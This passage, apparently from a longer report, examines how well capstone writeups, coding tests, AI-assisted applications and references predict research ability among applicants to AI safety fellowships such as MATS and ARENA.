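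Through Astra, yeedrag also got a written work test from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, and a half-hour interview with David Lindner of Google DeepMind. Lindner began with a coding problem, which yeedrag explained but didn't finish, and then asked about a research proposal in the application. yeedrag hadn't thought about the proposal for some time and called this a "big blunder". The applicant accepted by MATS for autumn 2026 was also unprepared when an OpenAI interviewer brought up one of their essays. Applicants who cite a capstone should reread it before any interview and be ready to explain what they would do next.

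That second applicant had no machine learning experience on their resume, but had written papers in mathematics and automated planning. They scored poorly on the coding test, and eight of nine streams rejected them. They thought they got an interview with the ninth mainly because their essay for it included a detailed plan for an experiment. So a public AI safety project isn't strictly necessary, at least for someone who has other research to show.

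Twelve mentors interviewed an applicant to the summer 2024 round who had more past work to show, and five made offers. The mentors asked most about two projects, a benchmark for removing dangerous knowledge from language models and work on testing AI autonomy at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They showed little interest in the applicant's software engineering or in a survey paper on AI deception. The applicant concluded that machine learning research close to a mentor's interests counts for much more than other experience. That conclusion fits the relevance multiplier that MATS adopted two years later, though the two projects were far bigger than a capstone.

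## How well public work predicts research ability, and what critics say

No published study appears to isolate the effect of a public capstone writeup by comparing the later research of similar people with and without one. The nearest evidence comes from MATS, which has compared fellows' applications with the ratings their mentors later gave them. A writeup could have affected several of the things MATS measured, but MATS didn't measure writeups separately.

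### Applications and mentors' ratings

Mentors rated each fellow's skill in the research area, execution of research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its aims, and MATS averaged the four ratings. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tries to predict that average for fellows in the three cohorts before summer 2026. The predictors were a coding test score, level of education and counts of the skills on the applicant's résumé. For the two later cohorts, they also included reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation.

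The analysis measures predictive accuracy with R², the share of the variation in ratings that the predictors account for. An R² of 0% means the prediction is no better than giving every fellow the average rating, and 100% means it matches every rating exactly. For values in between, the typical error falls by a smaller percentage than R². With an R² of 25%, for example, the typical error is only about 13% smaller than when every fellow is given the average rating, since √0.75 ≈ 0.87.

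The predictors explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variance in the three cohorts. MATS lists these figures beside its summary of "at most ~25%", though two of them are higher.

The raw figures are also too high. With so few fellows, even random numbers would appear to explain some of the variation in ratings, and adding more of them would appear to explain more. The writer seems to have used five predictors for the first cohort and nine for the others. The last column shows the figures after a standard correction based on those counts.

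| MATS cohort | Fellows | R² | Average R² from random predictors | Corrected R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 57 | 8% | 9% | about 0% |
| 8.0 | 67 | 34% | 14% | 23% |
| 9.0 | 55 | 26% | 17% | 12% |

The "at most ~25%" figure is about right after the correction, although MATS doesn't make that correction. In the first cohort, the application features did no better than chance.

Mentors' ratings are also an imperfect measure of research ability. MATS found that a single factor accounts for 60–70% of the variation across the four ratings, and suspects a halo effect, in which mentors who think well of a fellow rate them highly on everything. A high rating for research execution may therefore partly reflect a fellow's enthusiasm or being pleasant to work with.

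One comparison comes closer to testing the claim that work is better evidence than a résumé. MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* used a language model to sort the skills on fellows' résumés into "familiar", "applied" and "expert". The number of skills in each group explained 5–6% of the variance in mentors' ratings, while four scores from human reviewers explained 16–18%. Two of those scores covered research independence and publications, which is encouraging for people with work to show. But the other two covered motivation and technical execution, and the reviewers presumably read the résumés too. MATS calls the comparison unfair because it tested only a small part of the newer scoring system. The result supports having a person judge applications more than it supports preferring projects to credentials.

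### Predicting publications

Of these measures, the reviewers' score for publication record is the closest to public work. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* found that this score contributed more than any other feature to predicting which fellows would publish after the programme, in both cohorts that had the score. The full set of features gave AUCs of 0.78 and 0.75 in those cohorts, where 0.5 is chance.

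These results would probably be weaker with new applicants. One cohort had 21 fellows in the analysis, 10 of whom had published. The other had 87, but only 13 had published, perhaps because they'd had only about six months. The writer also fitted and tested the formula on the same fellows, which makes it look more accurate than it is.

Using past publications to predict future ones is also somewhat circular. Someone who arrives with co-authors, half-finished papers and a habit of submitting work will probably publish more, whether or not their research is better. A first forum post after a one-week project is much weaker evidence than a publication record.

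### Tests that predict admission but not performance

Before summer 2026, MATS gave applicants to three cohorts the same CodeSignal coding test. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that the scores predicted admission fairly well, with AUCs between 0.70 and 0.78, but did not predict mentors' ratings. The rank correlations between scores and ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02.

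A rank correlation compares two orderings of the same people. It is +1 if the orderings match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. So fellows who did better on the coding test were no more likely to impress their mentors.

MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* compares the composite score that MATS used in summer 2026 with scores on a five-hour research engineering task set by Megastream, a MATS stream that Anthropic and OpenAI run jointly. The rank correlation was 0.05 among the 87 applicants who finished the task. The margin of error runs from −0.17 to 0.26, so the data are compatible with no relationship or a modest one. The relevant research skills score, the part of the composite that a capstone is most likely to raise, predicted the task score no better (−0.07), though only 43 of the applicants had that score.

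All these correlations are smaller than they would be among all applicants, because they come from people who had already passed a selection process. Suppose a test score has a correlation of 0.5 with later research quality among all applicants, and a fellowship admits the top tenth by score. If both measures follow a bell curve, the correlation among the people admitted will be only about 0.23, because their scores are so close together. Statisticians call this range restriction, and it partly explains why the composite's AUC fell from 0.82 among all empirical applicants to 0.68 among those the streams saw.

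Selecting on several criteria can further distort the link between coding scores and fellows' ratings. An applicant with a weak coding score usually needed another strength to get in, and that strength may have helped them during the fellowship as much as coding skill helped others. Coding ability could then matter a good deal among applicants but show no link with ratings among fellows. MATS treats its coding result as robust because it appeared in three cohorts, but all three had this selection problem. The result is a reason not to rank strong candidates by their coding scores, but it doesn't show that applicants with the lowest scores would have done well.

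Likewise, if nearly everyone a fellowship admits has a good writeup, writeups will predict little among its fellows, even if they helped selectors spot weak applicants.

### What ARENA's surveys show

ARENA asks participants on the last day what they gained from the course. In the autumn 2025 course, ARENA counted 46 mentions of a most valuable gain in 26 answers: 14 of personal connections, 13 of confidence, 11 of machine learning skills and only 3 of building an impressive capstone. Five of 27 participants chose the capstone as their favourite part of the curriculum. In the summer 2026 course, none of ARENA's categories for the answers was about the capstone, and 3 of 26 participants chose capstone and careers week as their favourite.

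Six of those 26 had confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety, but all six had received their offers before the course began, so their capstones can't have helped. Two others were in hiring processes that came about because they were at ARENA or its host office, and the report doesn't link either to a capstone.

This is weak evidence against writeups, because the survey took place on the last day, when participants had just finished their projects and few employers could have read them. A survey six months later that asked who had published and what happened next would be far more useful.

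### Does ARENA teach people or pick them out?

The surveys also do not show how much of ARENA's value is signalling, which means showing selectors an ability participants already had rather than teaching them a new one. Lovkush Agarwal, a former ARENA teaching assistant who now works at MATS, argues in *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* that signalling is the course's main benefit to the field. Agarwal points out that many participants had already done AI safety research. Eight of the 26 participants in summer 2026 had prior AI safety experience, which gives this some support. Agarwal also knows of at least four people who took ARBOx, a two-week version of the course, and went on to selective fellowships. If two weeks are enough for that, it is unclear how much the rest of ARENA adds.

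Agarwal thinks the exercises teach the wrong skills, because they have known answers and ready-made tests, while researchers have to decide what to try. The proposed research sprints would give people practice at deciding what to try. Agarwal would also require anyone who claims to have attended to share what they produced, so that other programmes could judge it directly. This would correct a bias in what selectors see now, since people tend to publish the capstones that went well. But participants could no longer treat a first project as practice and keep it private.

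James Hindmarch, who runs ARENA's programme, replied that this was weak evidence, because the success of ARBOx participants could just as easily mean that a structured course makes people better applicants. In an unpublished analysis, ARENA found that attending made a difference to people near its admissions cut-off, but Hindmarch conceded that signalling might explain this too.

Agarwal then conceded that "signalling" might be the wrong word, and argued instead that ARENA, ARBOx and the fellowships all select for the same qualities, so the people they accept would probably have done well anyway. If so, having ARENA on a CV adds nothing to an applicant's chances, whereas it would help them get in if it were a signal. Success stories about published capstones are ambiguous in the same way, because the people who finish and publish a good project may be the ones who would have got offers without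 it.

Others in the discussion gave evidence on both sides. An organiser of ARBOx reported that participants rated the course 9.15 out of 10 on average for helping them develop technical skills, and gave much lower scores to statements about signalling. The organiser acknowledged that people are not very good at judging this about themselves. An ARENA graduate who had since completed MATS said that ARENA's exercises had done little for their research, and listed "the validation of being accepted" among the most valuable things they received. MATS may work similarly. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* reports that alumni who answered a survey most often attributed the fellowship's effect on them to connections and a stronger résumé, ahead of new skills.

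Agarwal's and Hindmarch's views moved closer over time. Both think doing ARENA is better than not doing it, and both would like to see more one-week research sprints. Hindmarch expects four weeks of sprints to be more effective than ARENA for people who already know its material, but doubts that enough people would learn it on their own. He would rather run the sprints as a separate programme. They still disagree about whether ARENA or sprints would be the better use of four weeks for the people who now attend, and agree that this is hard to measure.

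### Is a week long enough?

In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. They reported that even three-month fellowship projects are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. A one-week capstone with mentors on hand is therefore unlikely to distinguish them.

In response to the related worry that one-week sprints would produce superficial work, Agarwal has said that the main aim is to learn and that a high failure rate is normal in research. This is a good defence of the capstone as training, but it does little to reassure a selector who has to judge the author's ability from the result.

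Some of Teichman's interviewees nevertheless wanted trials of only four weeks, run purely to assess candidates, because they could then screen four or five times as many people. An employer who works beside someone for even four weeks sees how they respond to a failed experiment and how much help they need, which someone reading the finished project doesn't see, however long the project took.

### What AI help does to the evidence

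A polished post or repository is now weaker evidence of its author's ability, because a language model may have done much of the work. AI help is common in applications. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* found that a detector rated at least one answer as almost certainly machine-written for 37% of the applicants checked. The detector makes mistakes, particularly with people who use a model to correct their English, so the true share is uncertain.

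The optional research taste test in MATS's summer 2026 round shows that applicants can score highly with AI help. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that 24 applicants flagged for misusing AI scored 64 on average, the same as the 55 people in the top grade. Streams ranked 47% of the people in the top grade but only 3 of the 24 flagged applicants, so mentors seem to have discounted scores they couldn't trust. Applicants whose misuse nobody noticed would still have benefited from their high scores.

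A sensible sequence of experiments in a capstone may owe a good deal to the AI model the author used, so it is a weaker sign of the author's own ability than it once seemed. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models and human experts choose experiments on eight open-ended AI research tasks. It gave each participant a fixed problem, let them design a series of experiments and draw conclusions, and measured how much computing power they needed to reach a given score. Relative to the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts, the efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

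Models still seem to be worse than people at judging which question to study. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The estimated agreement among the researchers was 77%. The choice of question in a capstone may therefore still be evidence of the author's judgment, provided it didn't come from a mentor or a model. But the 77% figure comes from researchers who had discussed their disagreements and felt strongly about their choices, so a single mentor's opinion of an applicant's research taste is likely to be less reliable.

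Unlike a forum post, a formally published paper has passed review, but reviewers don't judge how much of it the author could have done alone. Raffel, in *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era*, notes that reputable conferences have accepted papers produced by AI systems. Submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, roughly doubled to about 40,000 in 2026, which Raffel attributes at least partly to AI.

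### Timed tasks, discussions and references

Selectors can set a timed task, but the research taste test showed that this doesn't stop applicants from using models unless someone supervises. Among the people who took that test, it predicted streams' choices about as well as the composite did, with AUCs of 0.63 and 0.62. The two scores were almost unrelated (a rank correlation of 0.03), so the test might measure something that the rest of the application doesn't. However, in MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, adding the test raised the composite's AUC by only about 0.05, with a margin of error that just includes zero. Agreeing with mentors' choices is also an easier standard than predicting good research, and the coding test failed to predict good research.

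A live discussion of the capstone takes less of applicants' time, since they have already done the work. The selector can ask why they chose that baseline, which result surprised them and what they would do if the main finding failed to replicate, or open the repository and ask for a small change. Teichman's interviewees complained that junior engineers often accept poor AI-written code without question, and asking for a change checks for this directly. An applicant may have used a model heavily and still answer well, which is probably fine, because most research jobs now involve using one. However, a fluent talker may seem to understand more than they do.

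References can show how someone works over months, which neither a task nor a conversation can. MATS's interviewees considered having worked with a candidate, or hearing from a trusted colleague who had, better evidence than credentials, interviews or even publications. MATS has an interest in this conclusion because its fellowship supplies such references, but the reasoning is sound.

The evidence for references is weaker. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* showed that streams favoured applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation. In the one cohort with data on both referee types and mentor ratings, MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that fellows with such a referee later got slightly higher ratings from their mentors, 7.65 against 7.31 out of 10. But knowing whether a fellow had such a referee did not improve predictions based on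 reviewers' scores. Fellows with a referee from academic AI or machine learning got lower ratings than the rest (7.18 against 7.67), although streams in the following round favoured applicants with that kind of referee too. These comparisons use only the referee's type of employer, so they don't test whether a detailed letter from someone the selector trusts predicts good research.

Letters would be easier to compare if mentors all answered the same questions. Teichman's interviewees suggested a standard evaluation at the end of a fellowship, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. A capstone mentor could fill in a shorter version, stating who chose the research question and how much help the author needed, because a selector can't learn these things from the writeup.
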